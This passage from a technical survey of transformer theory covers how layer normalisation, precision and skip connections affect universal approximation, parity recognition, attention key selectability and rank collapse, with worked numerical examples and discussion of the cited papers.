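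The same construction also has to count how often a condition holds, and counts don't have a fixed variance. It stores a count, divided by the sequence length, as a pair $(x,-x)$. The mean is then zero, but LN still multiplies the vector by an unknown positive factor. The MLPs from that point on have no bias terms, so scaling their input by a positive number scales their output by the same number. "True" becomes $(\delta,-\delta)$ and "false" becomes $(-\delta,\delta)$, where $\delta$ can be any positive number. The final answer depends only on a sign, so the unknown factor doesn't change it.

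Yang and colleagues state the general principle that layer normalisation has no effect on the result if every later layer scales in proportion to its input and the output doesn't depend on scale. Softmax attention doesn't scale this way. If all tokens double in size, queries and keys both double, so every score is multiplied by four and the attention becomes sharper. The principle therefore suits steps that involve only MLPs and end in a yes-or-no answer.

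Universal approximation needs outputs of the right size, so the unknown factor has to be close to one. Padding with large values achieves this, as in the previous section, and Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, show that two extra coordinates are enough. To a vector $x$ whose entries sum to $s$, they append $M - s/2$ and $-M - s/2$. With a suitable learned scale and $\varepsilon = 0$, the factor becomes

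$$\left(1 + \frac{\|x\|^2 + s^2/2}{2M^2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

A large $M$ moves all the vectors far from the origin. They then lie in almost the same direction, and projecting them onto a sphere barely distorts their relative positions.

Ni and colleagues apply this to an MLP with one hidden layer and a single normalisation. They don't treat skip connections or several normalisations in a row, but the argument extends to the transformers of Yun and colleagues. One of these transformers approximates the target to within half the tolerance, and on a bounded domain all its intermediate vectors are bounded. We add the two coordinates, and each sublayer subtracts half the sum of its update's entries from both, which keeps the mean at zero. The network has finitely many LNs, and each approaches the identity as $M$ grows, so a large enough $M$ keeps the error they add below the other half of the tolerance.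 The argument works for both Post-LN and Pre-LN.

So the theorem transfers to bounded domains at width $d+2$, but not at width $d$. Both arrangements end with an LN, which subtracts the mean and so confines its outputs to $d-1$ dimensions. At width $d$, the network therefore can't approximate a target whose output vectors fill all $d$ dimensions. For shallow networks, Ni and colleagues prove that the extra width is unavoidable. If an RMSNorm layer has fewer than $N+1$ coordinates, or an LN layer fewer than $N+2$, it can't copy all the vectors in the $N$-dimensional unit ball with an error below 1/2. RMSNorm loses one dimension because it maps every point on a ray from the origin to the same place, and LN loses another when it subtracts the mean.

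The extra coordinates also have to be large. In the three-cell example, the largest code is 130.67 and the look-up tolerates an error of 1/6. An $M$ of about 2,300 keeps the error in the code within that limit after one LN, and a network with many LNs needs a larger $M$.

### Theorems that include normalisation from the start

In *Measure-to-measure interpolation using Transformers* (2024), Geshkovski, Rigollet and Ruiz-Balet avoid padding. They model depth as continuous time and keep every token on the unit sphere, which captures LN's control of length but leaves out $\varepsilon$ and the learned parameters. They prove that a single transformer with time-varying weights can move each of $N$ input token distributions as close as desired to its own target distribution. The result requires tokens with at least three dimensions, a point of the sphere outside all the input distributions, another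 outside all the targets, and a map from each input distribution to its target.

Attention plays a similar role here to its role in the contextual mapping. If two input distributions overlap, a map that acts on each token alone can't send them to separate places, because a token in the overlap would have to go to both. Attention makes each token's movement depend on its whole distribution, so it can separate the two. Geshkovski and colleagues then rely on attention's tendency to gather tokens at a point, and use an MLP to steer those points to their destinations. For general targets, they approximate the required movement and run a separating step backwards at the end.

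When every target is a single point, the number of times the weights must change grows in proportion to $d \cdot N$. Each change corresponds to at least one new layer in an ordinary network. The result is closer to memorising $N$ examples than to approximating a function on every input in a region, so it complements Yun and colleagues' theorem.

LN can also supply the approximation power itself. When LN is applied to the pair $(t,-t)$, its first output is $t/\sqrt{t^2+\varepsilon}$, a smooth S-shaped curve. By a classical theorem from 1989, weighted sums of S-shaped curves can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* uses this kind of nonlinearity to prove universality for networks made of linear maps and many small LNs side by side. Earlier work from the same group, summarised by Ni and colleagues, found that deep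 LN networks only three units wide can fit any labels on a finite set of examples. A transformer normally applies one LN to the whole token vector, so it can't use these parallel constructions directly. LN still gives ordinary transformers some extra power by amplifying small differences, as the next section explains.

Normalisation can prevent universal approximation even in a wide network. Without a learned scale, each entry of a $d$-dimensional RMSNorm output is at most $\sqrt d$. Ni and colleagues point out that the activation $\max(0, t-\sqrt d)$ then always returns zero, so the network computes a constant.

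*Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) describes a more serious obstacle to a different kind of universality, in which one transformer with fixed weights can imitate many others when only the embedding of its input changes. The proof for attention alone extends to skip connections and MLPs, but Post-LN with arbitrary learned parameters makes this imitation impossible. A large learned scale can make a target network's outputs arbitrarily large, while the fixed network's outputs stay below a fixed bound. This problem does not arise in Yun and colleagues' theorem because one may choose new weights, including the LN scale, for every target.

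### One attention layer instead of many

The original proof uses many attention layers largely because it uses softmax to imitate hardmax. *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2023) proves that one single-head attention layer is enough, with one feed-forward network before it and another after it. The result covers the same permutation-equivariant functions on bounded domains, with the same averaged error. The paper also leaves out LN for simplicity, and the padding argument applies to its network too because the number of layers is fixed.

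A hardmax head returns only the best match, so its output can't reflect a change in any other token. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that one layer of hardmax attention can't compute a contextual mapping, however many heads it has. Softmax gives every token some weight, so its average depends on all of them.

In an example with three possible tokens, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the query, key and value weights all equal 1. The token 1/3 then receives an average of 0.51 when its partner is 2/3 and 0.70 when its partner is 1. One attention layer therefore distinguishes the two contexts, and the skip connection keeps the token's own value alongside this information.

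The general proof guarantees only a much smaller gap between codes, one that shrinks exponentially in the fourth power of the number of different tokens. For these three tokens and sequences of length two, the guaranteed gap is below $10^{-3400}$, although the simple weights above give a far larger one. The construction saves depth, but its guarantee relies on extremely high numerical precision.

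Other proofs are also meant to be simple. *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) also uses one attention layer and a simple feed-forward network. *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* replaces explicit constructions with conditions that one can check for many kinds of attention.

### Size, learning and precision

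Universal approximation guarantees that a suitable network exists, but that network may be far too large to build. The construction of Yun and colleagues needs about $n(1/\delta)^{dn}/n!$ blocks, which is roughly $3 \times 10^{94}$ for ten tokens with ten coordinates each and ten cells per coordinate. They show that the number of parameters has the best possible order if one assumes only that the target is continuous, because the network has to store a separate output for nearly every cube. Sharing parameters between tokens helps, since an earlier construction with residual networks needed $n!$ times as many parameters. But a practical model can succeed only if its target has much more structure than continuity, which the theorem doesn't describe.

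The theorem also does not imply that gradient descent would find the network. Kajitsuka and Sato trained small transformers without LN, with attention matrices of rank one, to label the words in a standard dataset. A one-layer model reached 98.7 percent accuracy on its training data after 800 passes, while models with three and six layers learned considerably faster. They conjecture that extra depth mainly speeds up learning. These results concern only how models fit the training data on one task, so they support the claim that one layer has enough capacity but provide little evidence about generalisation.

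Yun and colleagues also tested whether contextual mappings matter in trained models. They replaced the attention in a 12-layer BERT model with layers that need less computation and whose mixing weights don't depend on the input. Accuracy on a sentence-entailment task was 78.2 percent with ordinary attention, about 73 percent with either of two replacements, and 66 percent when every token received a plain average. The ranking fits the idea that distinguishing contexts matters, though the averaging model also had fewer parameters, 88 million against 110 million. Replacing only the first one or two attention layers with convolutions improved performance. Yun and colleagues doubt that trained transformers of fixed depth compute exact contextual mappings.

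Finite precision is a more basic limit. In the example with ten tokens, ten coordinates and ten cells, every valid code is at least $10^{209}$, and the proof guarantees a gap of only 0.1 between codes. Storing the codes precisely enough to keep them distinct would take more than 200 decimal digits, while a 64-bit floating-point number has about 16. Restoring LN by padding makes this worse, because $M$ would have to exceed $10^{313}$, which is beyond the largest number a 64-bit float can represent.

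With a fixed number of bits, an MLP can act as a look-up table that replaces LN, so limits on what such transformers can compute hold with or without LN, as Svete and colleagues note. Yun and colleagues' theorem fixes the input length, and the limits appear once the length can vary. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* proves that no fixed-precision encoder with periodic position encodings can recognise, at every length, the strings of zeros followed by an equal number of ones. Such an encoder can't distinguish positions a full period apart, so swapping a zero and a one at two such positions doesn't change its answer.

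## When layer normalisation changes what can be computed

Universal approximation theorems fix the number of tokens in advance, and at a fixed length a network with layer normalisation (LN) needs at most two extra coordinates. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, and a network that recognises one has to handle strings of every length with a single set of weights. In this setting, LN can change which languages a network can recognise, depending on the constant $\varepsilon$.

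The usual test case is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. Flipping any one symbol changes the answer.

### Hahn's bound, premise by premise

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that, in a transformer with softmax attention, changing one of $n$ input symbols changes the output by at most a constant times $1/n$. The proof depends on four premises.

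1. Attention scores stay between $-A$ and $A$, where $A$ doesn't depend on $n$. This holds if the weights are fixed and the token vectors, including their positional part, are bounded.
2. Every operation on a single token has a bounded rate of change (it is Lipschitz): moving its input by $r$ moves its output by at most $Kr$ for some fixed $K$.
3. The number of layers is fixed.
4. The changed symbol isn't at the position where the network gives its answer. Otherwise the skip connection would carry the change there at full strength.

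Because the scores are bounded, no token can receive a softmax weight above

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+(n-1)e^{-A}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

Changing one symbol therefore moves every other token's attention average by order $1/n$, and the MLP multiplies this by at most $K$. In the next layer, the changed token's value differs by a large amount, but its attention weight is of order $1/n$. The other tokens' values differ by order $1/n$, and their weights add up to at most one, so the total change is again of order $1/n$. The constant grows with each layer, but for a fixed number of layers it doesn't depend on $n$.

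Flipping one bit of a string with an even number of ones gives a string with an odd number. The network's outputs for the two strings differ by order $1/n$, where $n$ is the string length, so on long strings it gives both answers a probability close to one half. Its loss approaches that of guessing, although it may still give the correct answer a probability above one half for every string.

The bound can matter only for very long inputs. With $A = 5$, a single token can hold up to 96 percent of the attention among 1,000 tokens, but at most 2 percent among a million. Hahn points out that for any maximum length there is a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length, but its depth, weights or number of heads must grow with the maximum.

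The second premise fails under LN when $\varepsilon = 0$, because LN is then discontinuous at the origin. It multiplies the distance between $(\delta,-\delta)$ and $(-\delta,\delta)$ by $1/\delta$, which grows without bound as $\delta$ approaches 0. The first premise still holds, since LN keeps token vectors bounded. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* re-proves this boundedness with LN included.

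### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, first built a transformer without LN that decides parity correctly at every input length. It has two layers, two heads and nine coordinates per token. A classification token is added at position 0, and $n$ is the total number of tokens, including this one. The encoding of position $i$ contains $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$. If $k$ is the number of ones, the network works as follows.

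1. One head gives all tokens equal weight, so its average tells every token the values of $k/n$ and $1/n$.
2. The MLP at position $i$ computes $\frac1n\big[\max(0,k-i-1)-2\max(0,k-i)+\max(0,k-i+1)\big]$. This equals $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else, so it marks the position whose number is the count.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and the other favours even ones. The classification token takes the difference $s$ between what the two heads find. It is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

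For even $n$, the size of $s$ is $2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where $c$ controls how strongly each head favours its positions. The string 10110 has three ones and $n = 6$, so the MLP marks position 3. With $c = 1$, $s$ is 0.042, and the network gives "odd" a probability of 0.511. At $n = 1{,}000$, the probability of the correct answer is only 0.5000004. Its margin over 1/2 shrinks like $1/n^2$, faster than Hahn's bound requires. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no mistakes.

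They then added LN. As in the previous section, they used paired negatives and bias-free MLPs so that rescaling never changes the sign of the answer. One further layer sets every component to zero except the pair $(s,-s)$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, LN turns $s$ into $\pm\sqrt{d/2}$, however small it was, and a large output weight can then make the network arbitrarily confident. This step works for any transformer with LN that recognises a language, so Hahn's limit on confidence no longer applies to such transformers.

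### What a positive epsilon does to a fading signal

Chiang and Cholak note that the positive $\varepsilon$ in working software restores the second premise. For a pair $(\delta,-\delta)$, LN's output has size $\delta/\sqrt{\delta^2+\varepsilon}$. The table gives this size for a signal that shrinks like $1/n$ and for the parity signal with $c = 1$. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, every entry would be 1.

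| Length $n$ | $\delta = 1/n$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ | $\delta = 2\tanh(1)/n^2$, $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.000005 |

The output drops to 71 percent when $\delta = \sqrt\varepsilon$, which happens at a length of 316 for the first signal and about 22 for the second. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller extends these lengths only by factors of 10 and about 3. Chiang and Cholak measured the same pattern in their constructed networks. Layer normalisation with a positive $\varepsilon$ lowered the loss, but the loss still rose towards the level of guessing as strings grew longer. The loss didn't depend on length when $\varepsilon$ was 0.

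Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, turn this into a general theorem. They require the output to clear a fixed margin, such as above 0.1 for "yes" and below −0.1 for "no". If $\varepsilon$ is positive and the weights are fixed, then on long enough strings the network can recognise with that margin only functions that give every string of the same length the same answer. Even if new weights can be chosen for each length from a bounded set, the number of functions the network can recognise at each length stays below a constant, while there are $2^{2^n}$ yes-or-no functions on $n$ bits.

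"Long enough" can be extremely long, however, because LNs can work in series. At $n = 10{,}000$, the first LN raises the signal $1/n$ to only 0.03, but a second LN applied directly to that output raises it to 0.995. Post-LN allows this if the sublayer in between adds nothing. The length at which the signal drops to 71 percent grows about 316-fold with each further LN, to 100,000 tokens with two LNs and about 30 million with three. Kövér and colleagues bound the total amplification by $(1+1/\sqrt\varepsilon)^L$ for $L$ layers. With 12 layers and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, this factor is about $10^{30}$, and it appears twice in their bound on one symbol's influence. The theorem is correct but gives no useful limit for a 12-layer network at any practical length.

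A proof that sets $\varepsilon = 0$ may therefore still hold for a small positive $\varepsilon$ if the transformer has a few more layers, but only up to some maximum length.

In vectors with more coordinates than the two-coordinate example, LN may not amplify a small signal. It divides the whole vector by one number, so the signal stays small if any other coordinate varies by about 1. Yang and colleagues avoid this with an MLP that clips every coordinate to $\pm\delta$ before LN expands them all to $\pm1$.

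Precision also matters, because LN amplifies rounding errors along with the signal. The parity network must distinguish $k/n$ from $(k+1)/n$. The bfloat16 format, common in training, has eight significant bits, so it spaces numbers between 0.5 and 1 by 1/256. Beyond about 256 symbols, neighbouring counts can round to the same value, and no later normalisation can separate them.

### Getting past the bound without normalisation

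Hahn's first premise can fail too. Chiang and Cholak study a simpler language, FIRST, which contains all strings that begin with a one. The network only has to attend to the first symbol, but if its attention scores are bounded, the weight on that symbol shrinks as the string grows. Multiplying every score by $\log n$ prevents this. If the first symbol scores 1 and the others score 0 before scaling, the first symbol gets a weight of $n/(2n-1)$, which is just over half at every length. A network with this change can recognise FIRST as confidently as one likes, with or without LN, even when LN's $\varepsilon$ is positive.

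In practice, the change helped on inputs longer than those used in training. Standard transformers trained on short strings from FIRST often failed on strings of length 1,000, while those with scaled scores classified them all correctly. When Chiang and Cholak trained English-to-Vietnamese translation models on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested them on longer ones, scaling raised the BLEU score from 11.4 to 12.4. Scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

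Unbounded position vectors are another way out. Many constructions need a token to look up the content stored at position $q$. Yang and colleagues describe a method that relies on LN with $\varepsilon = 0$, the layer-norm hash, which encodes a number $x$ as

$$\mathrm{LN}(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{x^2+1}}\;(x,\,1,\,-x,\,-1).$$

Averaging over a prefix of length $i$ often yields $x/i$ and $1/i$ when the construction needs $x$. Layer normalisation removes a common positive factor, so the layer-norm hash, a normalised vector built from these two values, is the same for every $i$, and a query for position $q$ matches the key for position $q$ best. Theorists have used this to show that transformers that write intermediate steps can simulate a Turing machine.

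Transformers can do this kind of lookup without LN. If the encoding of position $j$ contains $j$ and $j^2$, the score $2qj - j^2$ is highest at $j = q$, and the best match leads by at least 1. With the layer-norm hash, the correct position beats its neighbour by only about $2\times10^{-8}$ around position 100. That is enough for hardmax with unlimited precision but far too little for ordinary softmax. In a Pre-LN network, the hash also needs an extra linear map before LN, to keep the token's other coordinates out of the normalisation. So a construction that uses LN for lookup may be making up for a poorer position encoding.

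### Keys that no query can select

LN also affects which tokens attention can pick out. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) splits LN into two steps. The first subtracts the mean, which projects the input onto the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones vector, and the second scales the result to length $\sqrt d$.

The projection in layer normalisation makes it easy to attend to everything equally. A query along the all-ones vector is perpendicular to every projected key, so all its scores are zero. Brody and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer of width 8, trained from ten random seeds to find the most frequent symbol in a sequence. With projection, the model learned to point its queries along the all-ones vector. Without it, the model still learned the task but took three times as many training steps. Equal attention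 is also possible without layer normalisation's projection. Chiang and Cholak get it in their first layer by setting the query matrix to zero, and a linear layer can perform the projection itself.

Scaling keys to unit length can change which of them a query can select. For example, suppose the keys are $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$. The third is the midpoint of the other two, so its score is always the average of theirs, and no query can give it the highest score on its own. After scaling, the keys are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and about $(0.71,0.71)$, and the query $(1,1)$ gives the third the highest score. In general, a key strictly inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region containing them) can never score higher than all of them. Distinct vectors of equal length lie on a sphere, so none is inside the convex hull of the others.

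Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer GPT-2-style model, again with width 8, on Wikipedia. Without scaling, 51 percent of the keys in the first layer and 32 to 37 percent in the other three were impossible to select. With scaling, every key could be selected, and the loss was lower.

A width of 8 is tiny, and a point is less likely to fall inside the convex hull of the others as the number of dimensions grows. Brody and colleagues say that both effects are less evident in larger models. Scaling also guarantees only that some direction singles out each key. A head with 64-dimensional queries in a much wider model can use only a 64-dimensional set of directions once its key matrix is fixed, so it may still be unable to single out some keys. The geometric fact holds, but the experiments don't show that it matters at the scale of current models.

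### Expressible but hard to learn

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with LN on parity in many settings, and none learned it. Their solution suggests a reason. It uses one weight to compute $k/n$, and the correct value of that weight is 1. In a string with 500 ones, a weight of 1.002 changes the count to 501, which marks the next position and reverses the answer. The loss rises and falls so quickly as this weight changes that gradient descent is unlikely to find the right value.

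Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that every transformer that computes parity is fragile in this way. They measure a function by its average sensitivity $as_n(f)$, the number of symbols whose flip changes the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. It is $n$ for parity, about $\sqrt n$ for majority (are there more ones than zeros?) and 1 for FIRST. They also define a "blowup", which multiplies together the largest amplification by LN in each layer. Up to a logarithmic factor and a small correction, they show that

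$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\text{blowup}^2\big]\;\ge\;\frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the weights. For parity the right-hand side grows like $\sqrt n$, so either the weights or the blowup must grow with the input. For majority and FIRST it doesn't grow.

Layer normalisation greatly magnifies the differences between a token's entries only when those entries are nearly equal, and small random changes to the weights usually make them less equal. Hahn and Rofin prove that if the width is more than 12 times the depth, an arbitrarily small random change to a parity network's weights produces an average squared error of almost 1 on long enough inputs. With labels of +1 and −1, that is about the error of a network that always outputs zero. Layer normalisation therefore lets a network compute parity confidently, but only at isolated points in the space of weights.

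Hahn and Rofin trained a separate model for each length from 4 to 30 and kept only the runs that converged. Some models learned parity, unlike Chiang and Cholak's. Sensitivity to random changes in the weights rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority, FIRST and a plain average. In training at length 25, the loss fell suddenly just as this sensitivity rose steeply and the blowup rose slightly but sharply. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, then shrank the weights while the blowup grew, as the inequality predicts.

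Having the model output the running parity after each symbol removes the difficulty. Each step then depends only on the previous parity and the next symbol, and the trained models remained robust at lengths of around 300.

Kövér and colleagues go further for $\varepsilon = 0$. They consider a transformer of width $D$ with $L$ layers and random weights, and call an input string insensitive if flipping any single bit leaves the network's answer unchanged. With probability 1, the network has at least $n^{(D-1)/(2L)-5}$ insensitive strings of length $n$ for all sufficiently large $n$. Parity and FIRST have none, so the set of weights that compute either of them at every length has zero volume. Majority has exponentially many, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

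They describe parity and FIRST as "provably unlearnable" on long inputs, which is stronger than what their theorem establishes, because the theorem concerns random weights and training doesn't draw weights at random. Their own models learned FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the guarantee also can't hold until $n$ reaches about 535, because below that length the guaranteed number of insensitive strings exceeds the number of all strings. Hahn and Rofin's theorem explains more of what happens in training, because it separates parity from FIRST as the experiments do. Both theorems concern encoders, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether models with a causal mask have the same limits.

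### Which claims can leave normalisation out

LN doesn't affect Hahn's second impossibility theorem, which concerns hardmax attention that selects a single token. Fixing a small fraction of the input symbols can draw all the attention to them, so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols. Such a network can't compute parity on long strings, even with low confidence. The proof allows any operation on a single token, so it covers LN with any $\varepsilon$.

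Upper bounds in terms of circuits also hold with LN. Svete and colleagues note that when the number of bits $b$ grows with the input, constant-depth circuits with majority gates can carry out LN's arithmetic. Their $\varepsilon$ is at least $2^{-b}$. At this minimum, with $b = 2\log_2 n$, $\varepsilon$ is $1/n^2$, and LN maps a signal of $1/n$ to 0.71 at every length $n$. Growing precision therefore allows $\varepsilon$ to shrink fast enough that LN's output stays constant as the signal shrinks.

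Positive results at fixed precision can also be proved without LN and still hold with it. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) builds transformers that evaluate logical formulas about what has occurred earlier in a string, and proves that they can still evaluate all the same formulas when LN is added. The proof uses an encoding that LN can leave unchanged.

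Layer normalisation changes what softmax networks can compute when they have bounded scores and fixed weights and must clear a fixed margin at every length. If no margin is required, Chiang and Cholak's network computes parity without normalisation. Chiang and Cholak think confidence is probably a poor measure of expressive power, because it can depend on details as small as $\varepsilon$, but Kövér and colleagues require a margin because a network can otherwise count as correct while its confidence vanishes. For networks that run on real hardware, requiring a margin is better, since rounding can erase a difference that shrinks like $1/n^2$.

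## Rank collapse and the skip connection

The best-known negative result about simplified transformers concerns networks without skip connections. Without them, each attention layer replaces every token with an average over the tokens, so after many layers the tokens may become impossible to tell apart. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that this happens extremely fast in networks made only of attention, if the weights and the initial differences between tokens are small enough.

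Later papers often cite the theorem as evidence that skip connections prevent this collapse, which is a separate claim and harder to establish.

### Why each layer cubes the distance

Dong and colleagues measure how far the token vectors are from being identical. They find the vector $x$ closest to all the rows of $X$ and subtract it from each row, which leaves a matrix of differences $R = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top$. If $R = 0$, all tokens are identical. To measure the size of $R$, they sum the absolute values in each row and each column, then take the geometric mean of the largest row sum and the largest column sum.

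Let $W = W_Q W_K^\top$. Substituting $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R$ into the attention scores gives

$$XWX^\top = RWR^\top + \mathbf{1}\,x^\top W R^\top + (\text{terms that are constant along each row}).$$

The softmax ignores any number added to a whole row of scores, so the terms in brackets have no effect. The middle term gives every token the same row of scores. Only $RWR^\top$ lets two tokens attend differently, and it contains $R$ twice, so halving the differences between tokens makes the differences between their attention patterns about four times smaller. Attention then applies these nearly identical patterns to $R$ itself, which supplies a third factor. For a layer with $H$ heads the result is

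$$\|R'\| \le c\,\|R\|^3, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $\beta$ is an upper limit, for every head, on the size of $W$ times the size of the merged value and output matrix. After $L$ layers,

$$\|R_L\| \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\|R_0\|^{3^L}.$$

With $c = 0.5$ and a starting distance of 1, the bound falls much faster than a quantity that halves at each layer:

| Layers | Bound from the theorem | Ordinary halving |
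|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0000000000009 | 0.0625 |

Classical results about products of averaging matrices give slower convergence, in which the distance shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. Attention converges faster because it computes its averaging matrix from the tokens, so the rows of the matrix become more alike as the tokens do.

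### How small the weights must be

The bound falls only if $c\,\|R\|^2$ is below 1. With $c = 0.5$ and a starting distance of 2, the bound rises to 4 after one layer and 32 after two, so it doesn't guarantee that the distance shrinks. Dong and colleagues state the condition as $c < 1$ for inputs whose initial distance is small.

Networks of ordinary size are far outside this range. For a network with the dimensions of BERT-base (768 coordinates per token and 12 heads of size 64) and independent random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, $c$ exceeds 20, and the theorem applies only if the starting distance is below about 0.22. For 128 tokens whose entries are independent and about 1 in size, the starting distance is well over 200. Dong and colleagues call their condition pessimistic because they saw collapse in many networks that don't meet it.

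Some condition on the weights is necessary, though. Suppose the two tokens are $(1, a)$ and $(1, -a)$, the score between two tokens is the product of their second coordinates, and the value matrix keeps the first coordinate and doubles the second. Attention without a skip connection then leaves the first coordinate at 1 and changes $a$ to $2a\tanh(a^2)$, which is close to $2a^3$ when $a$ is small.

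| Layers | Start at $a = 0.7$ | Start at $a = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.39 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 8.78 |

The same network merges one pair of tokens and pushes the other apart, with the boundary at a starting value of about $a = 0.74$. In the second column, each token soon attends almost entirely to itself, so attention stops averaging the two tokens. If the value matrix didn't double the second coordinate, $a$ would shrink at every layer from any starting point, because $\tanh$ is always below 1. Large enough weights can therefore keep tokens apart without a skip connection.

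Adding an MLP after each attention layer multiplies $c$ by the largest factor by which the MLP can stretch a distance. An MLP that can triple distances turns $c = 0.5$ into 1.5, so the bound no longer falls when the starting distance is 1. This weakens the guarantee of collapse but doesn't guarantee that the tokens stay apart. Dong and colleagues also concluded that layer normalisation plays no role, which later work disputes.

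"Attention Is Not All You Need" includes a toy experiment on the effect of weight size. A one-layer transformer learned to move two points along two circular arcs. Its outputs were then fed back in as inputs, so it behaved like a deep network with shared weights. Without a skip connection or an MLP, the two paths merged. The merging slowed as the hidden width grew from 32 to 128, and was hardly visible at 128. Wider layers start with larger weight norms, so this result fits the theorem, but width also changes other properties of the network.

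### Paths through the heads

Dong and colleagues explain the role of skip connections by splitting the network's output into paths. In a network with $H$ heads per layer and no skip connections, a path picks one head in each layer. Apart from bias terms, the output is a sum of $H^L$ products like the earlier single-head one, one for each path:

$$X_L = \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \big(A^{(h_L)}_L\cdots A^{(h_1)}_1\big)\, X_0\, \big(W^{(h_1)}_1\cdots W^{(h_L)}_L\big).$$

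The superscripts show which head the path uses in each layer.

A skip connection lets a path bypass any layer, so $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths go through exactly $l$ heads. With 12 layers of 12 heads, there are 23 trillion paths in total. One of them bypasses every layer, 144 use a single head, and 38 percent go through all 12 layers. Dong and colleagues suggest that the short paths stop the tokens from collapsing, and that a transformer therefore behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks.

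The theorem in "Attention Is Not All You Need" doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that long paths contribute little. The cubic convergence rate depends on every layer receiving tokens that the previous layer has already brought closer together. With skip connections, each attention matrix is computed from the full token representations, which may still be far apart. A long path is then only a product of averaging matrices, for which one can expect only the slower, classical convergence.

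Experiments support the ensemble view more directly. Dong and colleagues trained three small six-layer transformers to memorise random labels for 500 sentences, to sort eight letters, and to decide which of ten points lie on their convex hull. They then measured accuracy using only a random sample of paths of one length. Paths through a single head scored above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. The empty path carried no useful information. But a path that predicts badly alone may still correct the others in the full sum, so the test doesn't show that the long paths are unnecessary.

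### Removing the skip from trained models

Dong and colleagues also removed the skip connections from three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. They ran each model on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. At every layer, they measured the tokens' distance from a common vector and divided it by the overall size of the token matrix. Without skip connections, this relative distance fell rapidly towards zero in all three models, both before and after training. Keeping the MLPs didn't seem to help.

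Dong and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the result for MLPs. The MLPs had learned to process inputs that included the skip path, and removing it changed those inputs greatly. They expected collapse to slow down if the altered network were retrained. Researchers have since trained transformers without skip connections. *Cutting the Skip* (2025) describes an earlier method that did this by modifying attention so that token similarities don't collapse. The test on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet therefore shows what happens when skip connections are removed from networks that depend on them, and a network designed to work without them may behave differently.

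### Putting the skip back

Dong and colleagues prove only that networks with skip connections avoid collapse for some choices of weights. If every value matrix is zero, for example, attention adds nothing and the tokens stay as far apart as they started, at any depth. There are infinitely many such choices, including some with arbitrarily small weights, but the proof doesn't show what happens with other weights. Their upper bound for these networks is too large to be useful, and they posed finding a tight lower bound as an open problem.

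Dovonon and colleagues derive more specific predictions from the linear update $X + AXH$ introduced earlier, assuming the attention matrix $A$ and the weights $H$ are the same in every layer. If $\lambda_A$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ and $\lambda_H$ is an eigenvalue of $H$, each layer multiplies the corresponding part of the token matrix by $1 + \lambda_H\lambda_A$, so the part with the largest factor eventually dominates.

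The largest eigenvalue of an attention matrix is always 1, and it corresponds to the part that all tokens share. Suppose $A$ acts on two tokens and has rows $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. Write the tokens as $s + t$ and $s - t$, where $s$ is the shared part and $t$ is the difference. Attention turns the first token into $0.6(s+t) + 0.4(s-t) = s + 0.2t$, so the eigenvalues are 1 for the shared part and 0.2 for the difference. In the table, both parts start at size 1 and signs are ignored.

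| $\lambda_H$ | Skip | Shared part, factor per layer | Difference, factor per layer | Difference after 10 layers | Difference divided by shared part after 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | Yes | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.045 |
| −0.5 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 357 |
| +0.5 or −0.5 | No | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000001 |

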